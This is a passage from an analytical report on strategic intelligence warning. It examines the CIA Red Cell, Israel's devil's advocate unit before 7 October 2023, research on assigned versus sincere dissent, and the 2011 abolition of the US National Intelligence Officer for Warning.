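The four steps partly answer this objection because they help analysts choose among imagined threats. They write indicators only for the most dangerous possibilities and collect intelligence only where that is feasible. Suicide hijacking would have qualified because it could kill a great many people, it required a rare kind of recruit whose training might be visible, and some defences against it were simple. A hardened cockpit door also protects against other kinds of hijacking, so it would be useful even if the suicide scenario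 never happened. A plot that needs only a rented truck produces fewer signs, so money may be better spent guarding likely targets than watching for it.

But someone still has to decide which possibilities are the most dangerous, and the Commission does not say who should decide or how many possibilities to keep. The FAA's analysts made that judgement in 1999 and got it wrong. Bougen and O'Malley (2009) argue in *Bureaucracy, Imagination and U.S. Domestic Security Policy* that a bureaucracy should back its scenarios with data and demonstrations, so that the officials who set priorities don't dismiss them as fantasy. That would help, although Clarke's exercise was such a demonstration and had little effect.

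### What Congress enacted

The law that followed the report dealt mainly with how the agencies were organised. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 adopted three of the main proposals for the intelligence agencies:

- a Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who took over from the DCI as head of US intelligence;
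- a National Counterterrorism Center;
- a centre for intelligence on the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform*, an insider's account, describes the basic issues behind the Act as how much central authority the agencies needed and where to put it. The judge Richard Posner thought the Commission and Congress had both exaggerated the benefits of centralisation. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his book, he also accuses them of neglecting the scholarship on surprise attacks. That criticism is unfair to chapter 11, which draws on Wohlstetter and on practising warning analysts, but fairer to the recommendations.

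None of the three bodies had imagination as its task. The counterterrorism centre came closest, since the Commission wanted it to lead strategic analysis of terrorism and to provide warning. It also partly met McCarthy's request, because the Act barred it from directing operations but required it to plan them. After Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian passenger, tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit in December 2009, the White House found that the centre and the CIA had held the relevant information but had not put it together.

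Section 1017 of the Act did require the DNI to assign a person or office to ensure that agencies conducted red-team analysis where appropriate. But this analysis was meant to challenge the conclusions of existing intelligence reports, so it does little to help anticipate an attack that no report has discussed.

Ten years after their report, the former commissioners asked whether the government had institutionalised imagination. In *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States*, Gorton, Kerrey and colleagues (2014) wrote that this "can and must be done". Their "Imagination" section discussed cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and public fatigue with counterterrorism. They wondered whether a 2013 rifle attack on a Californian electrical substation was a sign of something larger, but did not propose an office to investigate. None of the six headings in their recommendations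 concerns imagination.

The House Intelligence Committee again quoted the Commission's line about bureaucratising imagination in August 2026 and warned that the country risked forgetting its earlier failure. None of the committee's 20 recommendations would create a body to do this. The closest thing to such a body was the CIA's Red Cell, created in September 2001, almost three years before the Commission reported.

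## Red cells and devil's advocates

The CIA's Red Cell and Israel's devil's advocate unit both exist to prevent surprise, and they do so by challenging judgements that other analysts have already made. If analysts have concluded that Hamas wants quiet in Gaza, for example, a contrarian unit argues that they may be wrong. Warning analysts instead look for events, such as a closed subway station or a suspicious pupil at a flight school. A contrarian unit has no list of indicators and usually has no information that its colleagues lack.

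This makes its success hard to judge. If an agency's main assessments are right 95 per cent of the time, a unit that argues against all of them will be wrong 95 per cent of the time while doing exactly what its founders wanted. *פרקליט השטן* (*Devil's Advocate*), the Israeli army's own book about its unit, asks whether counting hits and misses is the right test, and it probably isn't. It would be more useful to know whether the analysts under challenge looked for new evidence and whether anyone changed a plan, but these leave less of a record than a forecast does.

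The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where from the late sixteenth century an official had to collect every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. The Church closed the office in 1983, and the number of new saints then rose steeply. The army's book attributes the rise to the loss of this filter, but Pope John Paul II, who changed the procedure, wanted more saints and would presumably have found a way to create them even with the advocate in place.

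### The scheme of 1974

On 27 October 1973, three weeks after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, William Colby told Henry Kissinger that American intelligence needed "an automatic challenge" to its own consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) traces the idea through sixteen months of memoranda.

In January 1974, as an experiment, Colby's deputy, General Daniel Graham, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham then suggested that estimates which passed unanimously year after year might carry an annex arguing the other side, clearly labelled as artificial. His staff asked current and former managers about a permanent arrangement, and most disliked it. Some said that a person playing the role drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is acting. One national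 intelligence officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissent that the agencies themselves had no reason to believe. George Carver, who led the national intelligence officers, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it was rash to assume they always are.

Carver attacked something nobody had proposed. A devil's advocate makes sense if the majority is occasionally wrong and can't tell when. His complaint that devil's advocates are only acting was much stronger, and psychologists later found evidence for it.

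Richard Shryock, whose division had studied the 1973 failure, thought a good challenger would not share the experts' preconceptions or read all the current reporting. The study also noted that the options managers would accept were generally those least likely to have a real effect. In February 1975 Graham's successor offered Colby a compromise in which a senior officer would argue the dissenting case only on papers that were unusually important, controversial or dangerous to get wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided.

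### The CIA Red Cell

In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Micah Zenko, a researcher who interviewed more than 200 people for his 2015 book on red teams, describes how the CIA's Red Cell began. Around midnight on 12 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet called in his chief of staff and Jami Miscik, the agency's deputy director for intelligence. He wanted a group that would tell him things others didn't and make senior officials uncomfortable. Miscik and two senior analysts set it up the next morning. Tenet chose the name himself because it sounded conspiratorial.

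The first six or seven members included junior and senior CIA analysts, an analyst from the National Security Agency and a CIA case officer, but deliberately no terrorism expert. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that experts know their subject in detail but are the least likely to see another way of framing it. Shryock had made a similar point in 1974. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early group was too male and too white, and so missed how people in developing countries might see things. Her argument implies that leaving out experts removes only some of a group's shared assumptions.

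Members serve temporarily. Mark Henshaw, an analyst and novelist, served three years, and Clement's history of the agencies' integration mentions analysts from elsewhere doing tours.

The Red Cell's main freedom is that it doesn't need anyone's agreement, whereas the Watch Committee could publish only what every agency would accept. In the Council on Foreign Relations talk *Red Team*, Zenko says the Red Cell decides what to work on and skips the usual round of consultation. This independence causes resentment. In WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, Henshaw describes an expert with twenty years' experience who finds the Red Cell presenting a policymaker with a scenario he ruled out long ago, without having cleared it with him.

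Every released paper carries a notice that the Red Cell writes to provoke thought "rather than to provide authoritative assessment". The notice makes the arrangement tolerable to the experts because readers can't mistake the paper for the CIA's view, but it also lets busy readers conclude that they can safely skip the paper.

The Red Cell's early papers were memos of about three pages with titles like "The View from Usama's Cave". It later tried to time papers to the president's schedule, because a provocative memo goes unread if nobody in the White House is facing the problem it describes. Zenko reports that CIA directors, national security advisers and defence secretaries all told him they loved the Red Cell's work, but their praise is not evidence that it changed their decisions. Philip Mudd, then a senior official in the Counterterrorist Center, did not object to the papers but always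 asked, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?"

The Red Cell wrote only about terrorism for about a year, until Tenet extended its work to everything the CIA covered. One later paper, from February 2010, is public because WikiLeaks published it. In it, the Red Cell considered what might follow if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Clement writes that the unit "continues to this day", but little is known about its recent work.

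### Three papers on Iraq

The CIA has released several Red Cell papers from the weeks before the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. CIA (2003), dated 7 February, is numbered 102. If the numbering began at 1, the Red Cell was producing about six reports a month. Another paper, CIA's *Iraq* (2003), is about how to end the war. The Red Cell finished a third, CIA's *If Saddam Should Accept Exile* (2003), the day after President George W. Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave.

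| Date | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | What if Saddam escapes and fights on from hiding? | He hid for eight months after Baghdad fell, and an insurgency began, but he had no chemical or biological weapons to give it |
| 15 February | How should commanders handle Iraqi surrenders? | Most Iraqi soldiers simply went home, and no formal surrender took place |
| 18 March | What if Saddam accepts exile, or pretends to? | He refused |

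The first paper is impressive in places. Many observers expected Saddam to die in a bunker or be killed by his countrymen. The Red Cell thought that he might have prepared hiding places, that Iraqis alienated by American mistakes might shelter him, and that the Sunni centre of the country offered the best cover. American troops found him there that December.

Yet in the paper he also spreads powdered anthrax through government buildings and hands leftover weapons to al-Qaeda. The belief that Iraq had such weapons was the largest mistake in American intelligence at the time, and the Red Cell assumed it in all three papers. The unit may have questioned it elsewhere. But according to the February paper, the unit "was asked" to consider a missing Saddam, so it did not choose every topic itself. A requested topic tends to come with the requester's assumptions, and the unit then challenges a detail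 of the plan but not its premise. The Red Cell also made the threat look worse. After no weapons turned up, a presidential commission called for contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome" and did not merely take a harder line.

In its paper on surrenders, the Red Cell suggested letting ordinary troops keep some dignity, so that they might serve a new government, and aiming any bans at bodies such as the Special Republican Guard. That advice looks sound in hindsight. In May the occupation authorities dissolved the entire Iraqi army. It is not known whether the people who made that decision had seen the paper.

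### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel's unit is older and more formally established. Military intelligence, known as Aman, created it after the Agranat Commission's inquiry into the 1973 war. It consists of intelligence officers who write papers. Its formal name translates roughly as the review department, but Israelis know it as *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from Talmudic argument meaning "the opposite is more likely". A popular zombie film turned the idea into a fictional rule that when nine Israeli advisers agree, the tenth must disagree.

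The army's book lists the unit with two other safeguards introduced because of the 1973 failure. Analysts can set out differing views in separate documents, and research bodies in other agencies compete with Aman's. The separate documents are for analysts who really disagree, whereas the unit produces opposing arguments whether or not anyone believes them.

Yosef Kuperwasser, who wrote *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), had been head of Aman's research division, the unit's main target. He writes that the unit's officers were experienced and that the analysts respected them. They criticised the division's papers, wrote opposing ones, and examined sudden changes for the worse even when nobody thought them likely. Their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and to all the major decision-makers, which is better access than most warning officials in Washington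 had. But Kuperwasser, a brigadier general, outranked the unit's former heads and staff whom the army's book thanks by name. They were two colonels, a lieutenant colonel and a major.

By the early 2020s the unit's standing was uncertain. The book, which seems to date from shortly before the October 2023 attack, acknowledges that many people, including heads of research bodies, doubted the unit's value. It defends the unit by arguing that people can't reliably spot their own blind spots, so a culture of review requires an institution for it. It also discusses whether the unit should move to the national level and have a basis in law. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* says that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff.

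The proposal to move it makes sense given how Israel organises intelligence. Roll (2025) explains in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* that Aman leads on national estimates, has the largest strategic analysis unit and has no equivalent of a DNI above it. An officer who contradicts Aman from within therefore contradicts both his own service and the country's foremost authority.

### September 2023

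On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The head of the devil's advocate unit had warned four times in the preceding three weeks that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to a report by the broadcaster Channel 12 relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He circulated notes on 21 and 26 September, and argued the case in person at Aman's yearly strategic assessment session on the 26th and at a weekly discussion attended by Aman's chief on the 27th.

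The accepted view was that Israel had deterred Hamas. The officer argued that Hamas saw its situation getting worse, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He said both notes went to every decision-maker in the army and the government.

The account comes from a letter that he wrote in December, when every Israeli intelligence officer had reason to show that they had seen the attack coming, and that someone then leaked. Still, a false claim about dated notes with so many recipients would be easy to disprove, and the Cipher Brief also mentions the two assessments. Nobody has published the rest of the unit's output. If the unit had argued every autumn that Hamas was about to attack, the 2023 notes would be less impressive and the readers' indifference easier to understand.

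There is a good case that the unit worked and the leaders failed. The Cipher Brief calls the belief about Hamas an article of faith among policymakers and senior defence officials, and Stein (2024) argues that explanations of surprise must include leaders' worldviews and the political priorities these shape, as well as psychology and organisation. Aharon Haliva, who headed military intelligence at the time, had supported the publication of the army's book about the unit, but he evidently did not accept what the unit told him.

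But the notes also had limits. They reportedly predicted a confrontation, which in Gaza had usually meant rockets and air strikes. The prediction was based on regional politics and, as far as anyone has said, included nothing about how Hamas would attack. A minister who fully believed the notes might have readied the missile defences without reinforcing the thinly held border.

In late September or early October, a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, emailed the intelligence chief of the Gaza Division and other officers that Hamas's attack plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". The Institute for Defense Analyses also quotes a lieutenant colonel's reply to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant had little rank, and the published accounts do not suggest that anyone combined this evidence with the work of the devil's advocate, who had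 access to everyone but only a general argument.

An army inquiry published in February 2025 counted at least five more warning signs on the night before the attack, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. They included the activation of dozens of Gazan SIM cards and suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment. Officers found a plausible explanation for each one, mainly that similar things had happened before.

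A contrarian paper could have mattered here, even from a unit that keeps no watch, because it affects how the people on watch read later evidence. To take invented numbers, suppose an officer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack, and the night's signs are five times as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. The signs raise his estimate to about 5 per cent, and he may well go to bed. If the September notes had already raised his estimate to 5 per cent, the same signs would have raised it to about 21 per cent.

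The devil's advocate was also less alone than the story suggests. *7 October* (Bar, 2024) counts two documents from Aman and two from the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, that gave strategic warning of war before the attack. Another was due to go out on 8 October. The documents warned of a growing danger, including a war on several fronts at once. This weakens the idea that leaders suppressed a single dissenter. The leaders had several general warnings, but apparently none that led them to defend the Gaza border that weekend.

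The leaders failed to use the unit, and its design made that easy. Gates's 1992 procedure required every American agency to answer a warning in writing, but nothing published about the Israeli notes indicates that anyone had to answer them.

Reform since then has been hard to see from outside. Roll sums up the long debate over who should estimate threats for Israel as "several committees, no far-reaching action". Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of active intelligence reservists wrote to the State Comptroller, the government's auditor, to complain of silenced dissent and a lack of reform. The army has said little in public about any changes to the devil's advocate unit.

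### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists have tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only acting, as the managers complained in 1974. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues, compared groups in which one member really disagreed with the rest to groups in which one member was openly assigned to play devil's advocate. Depending on the group, the others knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that she did not, or did not know her view. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate.

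The first version is the troubling one for Israel's unit, because an advocate who believed her own case, and whose colleagues knew she did, still had less effect than someone with no assigned role. In September 2023 the head of the unit seems to have believed what he wrote, but his warning came from an office whose job was to disagree, which may have weakened its effect on readers.

In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and three colleagues found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to come up with further arguments for the view they already held, so the exercise strengthened the opinion it was supposed to test.

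Other experiments show more benefit from assigned dissent, mostly because they compare it with no dissent at all. Charles Schwenk, a management scholar, pooled earlier studies in 1990 and found that decision-makers who heard a devil's advocate did better than those who received only an expert's recommendation. David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus, although members of the consensus groups were happier with the experience. Together, the results suggest that an assigned dissenter is better than none and a sincere one is better still. But they all come from short laboratory tasks, and a permanent unit has years to earn or lose respect.

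Since the 1970s the American agencies have increasingly preferred structured analytic techniques, set procedures that make analysts test their own reasoning. Marchio thinks they caught on partly because they were less confrontational. The evidence for them is thin. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel and colleagues gave a probability problem to 50 analysts. Half had just learned the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every explanation. The other half, who used no special method, were slightly more accurate. But correcting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61 per cent.

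Forcing analysts to doubt their judgements can also do harm when they are already too cautious. The Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel had scored earlier were underconfident, so challenging every judgement might have made their forecasts less accurate.

### When dissent reassures

James Thomson, who had worked on Asia in the State Department and the White House, described in The Atlantic in 1968 how dissent over Vietnam had become comfortable. George Ball, the number two at the State Department, sincerely opposed escalating the war. His colleagues came to treat him as the house devil's advocate and regularly invited him to speak. Ball felt he had done his duty, the others felt they had given the opposing case a fair hearing, and the escalation continued.

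If a unit objects to everything, its objection is as likely when the main judgement is right as when it is wrong, so the objection itself carries no information. The reader can learn only from the unit's arguments, which take time to read. But if 5 per cent of judgements are wrong, and a unit objects to 60 per cent of those and only 10 per cent of the right ones, a judgement it objects to has about a 24 per cent chance of being wrong. This is a reason to let a contrarian unit choose its targets and stay silent on the rest, as the Red Cell can but a strict devil's advocate cannot. The unit could also state how likely it thinks its alternative is, so that readers could tell an exercise from a warning.

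Richard Haass, who was at the State Department when the Red Cell began, raised a related worry with Zenko. He suggested that once a group calls itself a red team, people can dismiss it as a bunch of gadflies. Zenko agreed that readers had grown used to the Red Cell and expected it to think differently.

Rotation helps a little. New members bring new doubts and are not yet known for a single complaint. But a member on a three-year tour will need his next job from the people he criticises, and this may soften the papers he writes in his final year. Where the unit sits in the building involves a similar compromise. Groups placed too close to the staff they criticise come to think like them, but groups placed apart can be ignored. A Marine red-teamer told Zenko that his group had been like children at the kids' table, in a separate room where nobody really listened.

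Both units have had direct access, which stops a middle manager from suppressing a paper but does not make an unwilling reader act. Before September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration had a red team that repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The team reported its results up the chain of command, and they were far stronger evidence than any memo could offer. The agency usually responded with a letter or a small fine, and arbitration then cut the fine to almost nothing.

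The compromise that Colby left undecided in 1975 contained a partial answer. Where a mistaken estimate could do very serious damage, the devil's advocate and the officer in charge of the estimate would have had to report in writing to the DCI or the heads of the agencies. That officer would at least have had to sign a reply defending the main judgement.

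## A dedicated unit or every analyst's duty

In 2011 the United States abolished the post of NIO for Warning, though the CIA kept its Red Cell. Officials then described warning as the mission of all analysts, according to Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*. Critics of the change argue that making every analyst responsible for warning leaves nobody accountable when it fails.

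For *Focused on foresight*, Erdmann and Mendonca interviewed Kenneth Knight in June 2009, when he held the post. He had six or seven people to cover the whole world. None of them was the leading expert on anything, and Knight told them to get used to being "the dumbest guy in the room". Their job was to find the experts and challenge their assumptions.

Knight, whose father had been a Washington policeman, compared warning to two kinds of police work. On a stakeout, analysts watch a known danger, such as one country preparing to invade another. Walking the beat means looking for anything out of place. Knight felt fairly confident about the stakeouts, which usually had analysts assigned to them, and wanted his own staff to focus on the beat. He also worried about crying wolf, so he waited for more evidence before warning of anything that would do only moderate damage.

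### The decision of 2011

When the post was abolished, James Clapper was the DNI and Christopher Kojm chaired the National Intelligence Council, which included the post. Both have written about the reforms of those years, but neither *Change and Continuity* (Kojm, 2015) nor *Reorganizations* (Clapper, 2024) mentions the abolition. Weinbaum and colleagues give the year and the argument for a shared duty, but they don't say who made the decision or cite an official reason. An official explanation may exist elsewhere.

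On 10 February 2011 Clapper told the House Intelligence Committee that he had decided to "reduce or eliminate functions not required by law or executive order" if they were not core missions, according to FAS's *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized* (2011). This may help explain the closure of the warning post, which was easy to cut under that test. A DCI's directive had created it, and the law that Kojm quotes requires a council of senior analysts without listing their subjects. But closing an office of six or seven people cannot have saved much money. During Kojm's five years the council also appointed its first NIOs for cyber issues and for technology, so it could still add posts for subjects it thought important.

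Clapper's other reform may explain more. In August 2010, days after taking office, he presented his senior staff with a plan to unify the agencies' work. He then created a National Intelligence Manager for each region and subject, who would answer for everything the agencies did on it, from collection and analysis to budgets and training. If one manager already answers for Russia, an officer who warns about every region, including Russia, can seem redundant. This is an inference from the design, as Clapper doesn't give this reason in his article.

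The post also ended in the year of the Arab uprisings, when some members of Congress complained that the agencies had given too little warning of the revolt in Egypt, but none of these accounts connects the two.

The doctrine that "every analyst is a warning analyst" predates 2011. The preface to a January 2003 paper by Jack Davis calls it a longstanding conviction at the CIA. The 1979 directive had also made all intelligence personnel responsible for warning, but it formally established a specialist to lead them. In 2011 the government eliminated the specialist's position while keeping the general duty.

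### Where the work went

The regional NIOs and the new managers inherited most of the responsibility, and they were very busy. Kojm reports that between 2010 and 2014 the council tripled its output for senior policy meetings and doubled its output overall, with 6 per cent fewer staff. He credits the managers, who relieved the NIOs of administrative work. He also says that most of the council's work answered or anticipated policymakers' requests, and that it initiated only a few major pieces a year. This is a problem for warning, because officials don't ask about a threat they haven't thought of. But long-range analysis survived, since the council also produced about 50 per cent more national estimates than in 2010.

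The armed forces kept a more recognisable warning system. From 2012 the Defense Warning Network linked warning work across the US defence organisations. Proctor (2024), a former senior analyst there, describes its methods in *The Warning Renaissance*. The network separates enduring problems, long-standing threats usually tied to a military plan, from emerging ones that deserve temporary attention. Analysts write down what normal looks like, choose indicators, and move a "watch condition" from 4 (an environment in which a crisis could develop) to 1 (an imminent crisis). This is meant to show leaders how little time they have left to decide. The DIA had used a similar scale in 1990.

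The network serves the defence organisations, so it did not replace the NIO for Warning, who had looked across every agency and could go straight to the President in an emergency. Even the defence side lost some seniority. The scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, whose criticism of these changes Proctor summarises, point out that the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate gave up its independent deputy for warning.

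Warning became less visible in official plans too. Weinbaum and colleagues found that the DNI's 2014 strategy mentioned it only once and that a directive on analytic standards did not mention it. By 2018 the National Intelligence Council was testing whether some of its NIOs needed a special adviser on warning. Weinbaum and colleagues thought this looked like a return to the old idea under a different arrangement.

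### The case for sharing the duty

Davis wanted line analysts to do most strategic warning because they know the subject and have the databases, the contacts and regular dealings with policy officials. Their knowledge of the subject matters most when the signs of trouble are local. Davis imagines a friendly government that depends on the loyalty of its army. One sign of danger might be the price and quality of rice, because these affect the mood of the public and of junior officers' families. A generalist in Washington who covers the whole world is unlikely to think of tracking them.

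A separate office can easily become isolated. Weinbaum and colleagues report the objection that a central warning post depends too much on its holder's personality and ends up without institutional backing. Two examples from the history give this objection some support: the shuttle bus between Langley and the Pentagon, and Charles Allen's failure to persuade the White House over Kuwait.

The normal system can also produce good warnings on its own. In October 1990 a national estimate correctly warned that Yugoslavia was close to collapse, but senior officials ignored it because the message was unwelcome. Manosevitz, in *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, notes that Gentry and Gordon use the case as an example of accurate warning. The case is awkward for their wider argument, because a national estimate is the ordinary joint work of the agencies, and a better-placed warning unit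 would not obviously have stopped officials from ignoring it.

The most serious objection to a separate office is that it makes everyone else worse at warning. The 1992 task force found that agencies could treat the NIO for Warning as a substitute for doing the work themselves, even though the task force wanted more warning specialists.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that line analysts would spot a developing threat 60 per cent of the time, and a small unit would spot it 30 per cent of the time, independently of them. Together they would catch 72 per cent of threats (1 − 0.4 × 0.7). But if the line analysts relaxed because the unit existed, and their rate fell to 40 per cent, the combined rate would be 58 per cent, slightly lower than the line analysts would have achieved without the unit. The unit is worth having only if the line analysts' rate stays above about 43 per cent. Nobody has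 measured how far line analysts relaxed when the NIO for Warning existed, or whether they worked harder at warning after 2011.

The unit also has to notice different things from other analysts. If it reads the same reports with the same assumptions as they do, the two rates are not independent, and the unit adds much less than the example suggests.

### The case for a dedicated unit

Knight explained to Erdmann and Mendonca why experts miss surprises. Analysts rise in their field because they have a good framework for making sense of large amounts of information. Surprises often come when that framework stops working, and abandoning it during a crisis goes against human nature. Knight thought training could help, but he also wanted an institution that assumed analysts would always have biases and checked for them.

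Before the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the agencies judged in September 1962 that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba, when missiles were already arriving. Davis attributes this error to analysts' sense of how things usually worked, which did not allow for a Soviet leader who was misinformed about how serious the American warnings were. He also points out that a line analyst who issues a warning often appears to be discrediting the conclusions of close colleagues. A specialist from another office does not have to keep working with those colleagues.

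The other main difficulty with making warning every analyst's duty is that it has to compete with the questions senior officials ask every day. According to Davis, US staff cuts in the 1990s fell much harder on strategic warning and longer-term analysis than on current support to policymakers, and after the September 2001 attacks managers moved still more analysts to tactical warning. Canada has had a similar problem. Gilmour, in *Does Canada Have Anything in the Way of a Strategic Warning Intelligence*, recalls from his years in Canadian national security that officials asked what was happening or had just happened, and rarely what could happen.

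The 1992 task force also found that warning analysts spotted more threats because they were looking for them. This fits Knight's experience, though it is based on the judgement of expert witnesses rather than a measured comparison. Together with the finding about substitution, it suggests that a unit needs a way to keep line analysts involved.

Supporters of a unit disagree about who should work in it. Knight saw the use of non-experts as a strength. Gilmour, following Gentry and Gordon, considers expertise essential because analysts need it to recognise which anomalies matter. Both positions are reasonable, but a staff of seven can't be expert in everything. Davis offers a sensible solution, suggesting that specialist offices give line analysts a temporary base where they can work on a warning away from the pressures of their home unit and then go back.

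### Five models and a small senior unit

Gentry and Gordon set out the choices in their 2019 book *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, which grew out of a course they taught at the National Intelligence University. Manosevitz counts five models, and Proctor adds a sixth, having no effective system. The example of the United States since 2011 is Gentry and Gordon's, but the others below may not be.

| Model | Who looks for threats | A near example |
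|---|---|---|
| Leaders as their own analysts | The head of government, from raw reports | Stalin before the German invasion of 1941 |
| Every analyst a warning analyst | Line analysts, alongside other work | United States since 2011 |
| Separate organisation | A specialist body outside the line units | National Indications Center, 1954–1975 |
| Hybrid | Line analysts and specialists together | United States under the NIO for Warning |
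| Whole of government | Policy departments as well as intelligence agencies | Partly, Davis's proposal to involve policy officials |

Gentry and Gordon reject the second model because they think line analysts cannot do warning well and their managers are unwilling to support it. They propose a small unit of senior analysts who could bypass the normal process for coordinating papers with other offices. Shackelford, reviewing *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, describes them as favouring a hybrid. The two accounts are compatible, since line analysts would keep working alongside the unit.

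The exemption from coordination would stop other agencies from weakening a warning until it had almost no content, as they did with the Watch Committee's reports. But Manosevitz, himself an intelligence officer, objects that Gentry and Gordon do not deal with the risks of groupthink, confirmation bias and selective use of evidence. Coordination is irritating, but it forces the writers to hear from people who may know, for example, that an alarming troop movement happens every October. Without it, a few senior people who agree with one another could become very sure of something false.

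As a middle course, other agencies could have the right to answer a warning but not to delay or edit it, much as in Gates's procedure of 1992. They could expose selective evidence in a written reply without reducing the warning to another compromise sentence. The unit could also score its forecasts to learn over time whether it was overconfident. Manosevitz criticises Gentry and Gordon for dismissing prediction markets too quickly, since nobody can improve the accuracy of warnings without tracking them.

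A small unit also needs to hand emerging threats over to the line analysts, and Gilmour asks when it should do so. If it keeps every threat it finds, it gradually becomes another line office, with a daily workload and no time to look for the next surprise.

### Moving policy officials into the process

Davis wanted to change who took part in warning more than where it was done. He proposed making warning a responsibility of the whole government. Policy officials would help choose the topics, methods and indicators, and then help monitor them. At first, analysts would ask their main readers which developments worried them most. Once officials trusted the system, analysts could choose more of the topics themselves.

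This might have helped before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Suppose that in the spring of 1990, before any Iraqi troops moved, White House and Pentagon officials had agreed with analysts on which signs would distinguish an invasion from a bluff, and had included supplies near the border. The supply movements of late July would then have met a standard the officials had set themselves. They might still have trusted Mubarak, but they would have found it harder to argue that the evidence was ambiguous.

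Officials might leave out threats that embarrass their own policy. Davis acknowledges that policymakers pressed analysts too hard over Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s. His main safeguard is that senior leaders should tolerate no abuse, which is weak if those leaders are applying the pressure. He also cites a 1996 commission that considered ignored analysis a bigger problem than politicised analysis. His paper appeared two months before the invasion of Iraq, which made politicisation look much more serious. It would be safer to let officials help decide what to add to the list, but not let them remove anything.

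### Proctor's four functions

Proctor approaches the dispute by splitting warning into four jobs. He based them on themes he coded from the literature and from interviews with practitioners. The table applies the four jobs to Russia and Ukraine, an example added for this report.

| Function | The job | What it would mean for Russia and Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory warning | Find new threats and decide which deserve attention | Ask, before 2014, whether Russia might seize Crimea |
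| Transition warning | Follow a known threat as it becomes more likely | Track the Russian build-up during 2021 |
| Dynamic warning | Reassess quickly as a crisis unfolds | Estimate the date and direction of the attack in February 2022 |
| Explicit warning | Persuade those who can act | Convince the White House, Kyiv and European allies |

Proctor argues that one person can probably do only one or two of these kinds of warning well, and that an organisation should know who is responsible for each. That makes the choice between a unit and a shared duty less stark. Line analysts and the Defense Warning Network are well suited to transition warning, which is Knight's stakeout. The argument for a dedicated staff is strongest for exploratory warning, Knight's beat, because daily reporting is most likely to crowd it out. Explicit warning needs someone senior whom leaders know and trust, a role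 that neither a junior line analyst nor an isolated unit can easily fill.

Proctor's method can show how practitioners think about warning, but not whether agencies organised this way would warn better. It still helps to sort the cases since 2011, because they did not all require the same warning work.

### Crimea in 2014 and Ukraine in 2022

The abolition may not be to blame for the surprise over Crimea in 2014. Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv in late February after months of protests. On 26 February Russia ordered a large surprise exercise near the Ukrainian border, and early the next morning armed men seized Crimea's parliament. Russia annexed the peninsula in March. Weinbaum and colleagues describe a familiar argument about this and other surprises of the period, such as the rise of the Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. Intelligence agencies said they had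 warned, while some policymakers said the warnings came too late or that the United States had no workable way to respond.

Vladimir Putin later said that he decided to take Crimea in the early hours of 23 February. If that is true, nobody could have reported the decision more than a few days before the invasion. Analysts also had less to see than in most invasions, because Russia already had forces at its naval base in Sevastopol. In January, they could have asked how Russia would protect that base if the government in Kyiv fell. An NIO for Warning might have put that question to the Russia experts. But the experts could have thought of it themselves, and the NIO might have been working on another subject that month, such as North Korea.

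The warning before Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was far more successful. American officials began alerting allies in the autumn of 2021, and in early November the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow to caution the Kremlin. The US government then published some of its intelligence, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack. The United States had no NIO for Warning at the time, so this case is the best single piece of evidence for making warning every analyst's duty.

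Russia had massed troops near Ukraine that spring and then withdrawn some of them without invading. Proctor warns that repeated build-ups of this kind can make the next one look normal. This makes it more impressive that the American government took the second build-up seriously.

But by 2021 Russia had been fighting in Ukraine for seven years, and analysts across the agencies and the armed forces were assigned to watch it. They saw months of preparations and evidently had very good sources on Russian plans. The success therefore shows that a government can follow a known enemy without a central warning officer, which even Knight would have expected, but it doesn't show whether that government will notice a danger nobody has been assigned to watch.

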